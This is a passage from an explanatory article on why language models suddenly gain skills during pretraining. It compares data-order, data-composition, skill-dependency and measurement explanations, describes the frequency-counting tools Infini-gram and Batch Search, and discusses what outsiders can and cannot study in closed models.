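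The calculation is also approximate. The formula for single examples assumes plain gradient descent, but Pythia used Adam. The researchers also had to use the weights at the last checkpoint instead of those at each step. In a small model where they could calculate both versions, the correlation between them was only 0.62 early in training but rose to 0.95 later.

Changing the data order seemed to alter the results slightly more than changing the starting weights. But this comparison relied on the released weight-seed models, which Tang and colleagues found had trained from Pythia's own starting weights, although they were described as starting from different ones. Because the analysis only observes training runs without altering them, it also cannot show that giving a model more technical text late in training would help.

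### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what the tests should find if a single explanation accounts for a jump.

| Test | Order artifact | Composition effect | Dependency between skills | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the relevant text just before the jump | Surplus | No surplus | No surplus | No surplus |
| Train on a new shuffle | Jump moves with the text | Jump stays | Jump stays | Jump stays |
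| Plot equally hard skills against exposure count | No fixed pattern | Curves line up | Dependent skills need extra exposures | Depends on the threshold |
| Spread the surplus over the whole run | Jump disappears or moves | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Halve the relevant text throughout | Smaller jump at the same step | Jump takes about twice as long | Little change if the prerequisite is the bottleneck | Apparent jump may shift |
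| Halve the text for a prerequisite | No change | No change | Jump comes later | No change |
| Change the threshold or checkpoint spacing | Jump stays | Jump stays | Jump stays | Jump moves or disappears |

Real cases may combine several of these. In the experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, models could not learn individual facts at a useful speed until they had formed the right attention patterns. A cluster of mentions of a fact would mostly have little effect before that point, but a cluster soon after it might produce a jump. If the data were reshuffled for many runs, the jump would follow the clusters but never come before a certain step. A researcher with one run would see only a jump after a cluster and might call it an artifact of the data order. After ten runs, the researcher would start to see the earliest step at which the jump can happen.

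### Tools, and what closed models prevent

Infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections, counts how often any sequence of words occurs in a corpus. Michaelov and colleagues used its public service for the Pile and built their own index for OpenWebText. These totals don't show the training step at which a model read each sequence. To find that, Merullo and colleagues wrote Batch Search, which records every appearance of chosen terms in the batches a model read. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for 10,000 terms took roughly a day on 900 processors.

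Neither tool can directly find a construction that has no fixed words, such as a relative clause without *that*. Researchers need software that analyses grammar, which is much slower, but they could save time by sampling. If a construction occurs in 1% of sequences, a sample of 10,000 sequences from each interval would contain about 100 examples, give or take 10, which is enough to notice a 50% increase. Sampling wouldn't work for a fact that occurs in one in a million sequences, so researchers would have to search the whole interval.

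The OLMo models are a good alternative to Pythia for retraining because their code, data and data order are public. Modified versions of the OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 training software can insert chosen text into a training run, according to the *Installation* page of pretrain-experiments.

Outsiders can do almost none of this with closed models, because they have no intermediate checkpoints to test and no training data to count. A public corpus is not enough either if the order of training is unknown. GPT-J's training corpus is available, but Merullo and colleagues did not have its batches, so they could compare only the finished model with counts from the whole corpus.

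Researchers found a way to estimate frequencies in secret training data from a model's weights. They trained a statistical model on OLMo's linear representations and known counts, then applied it to GPT-J. For 65% of the objects in their list of facts, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count. Some errors were far larger. The estimate for the star Arcturus and its constellation was 346 times too high. These estimates are totals for the whole training run, so they don't show when the model saw the text.

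A developer who cannot release the training text could still publish how often each item on an agreed list of constructions and facts occurs between one checkpoint and the next. With these counts and the checkpoints, outsiders could test whether the items are spread unevenly through training and whether they occur more often than usual before the model's performance on them jumps. Only the developer, however, could move the text and train again.
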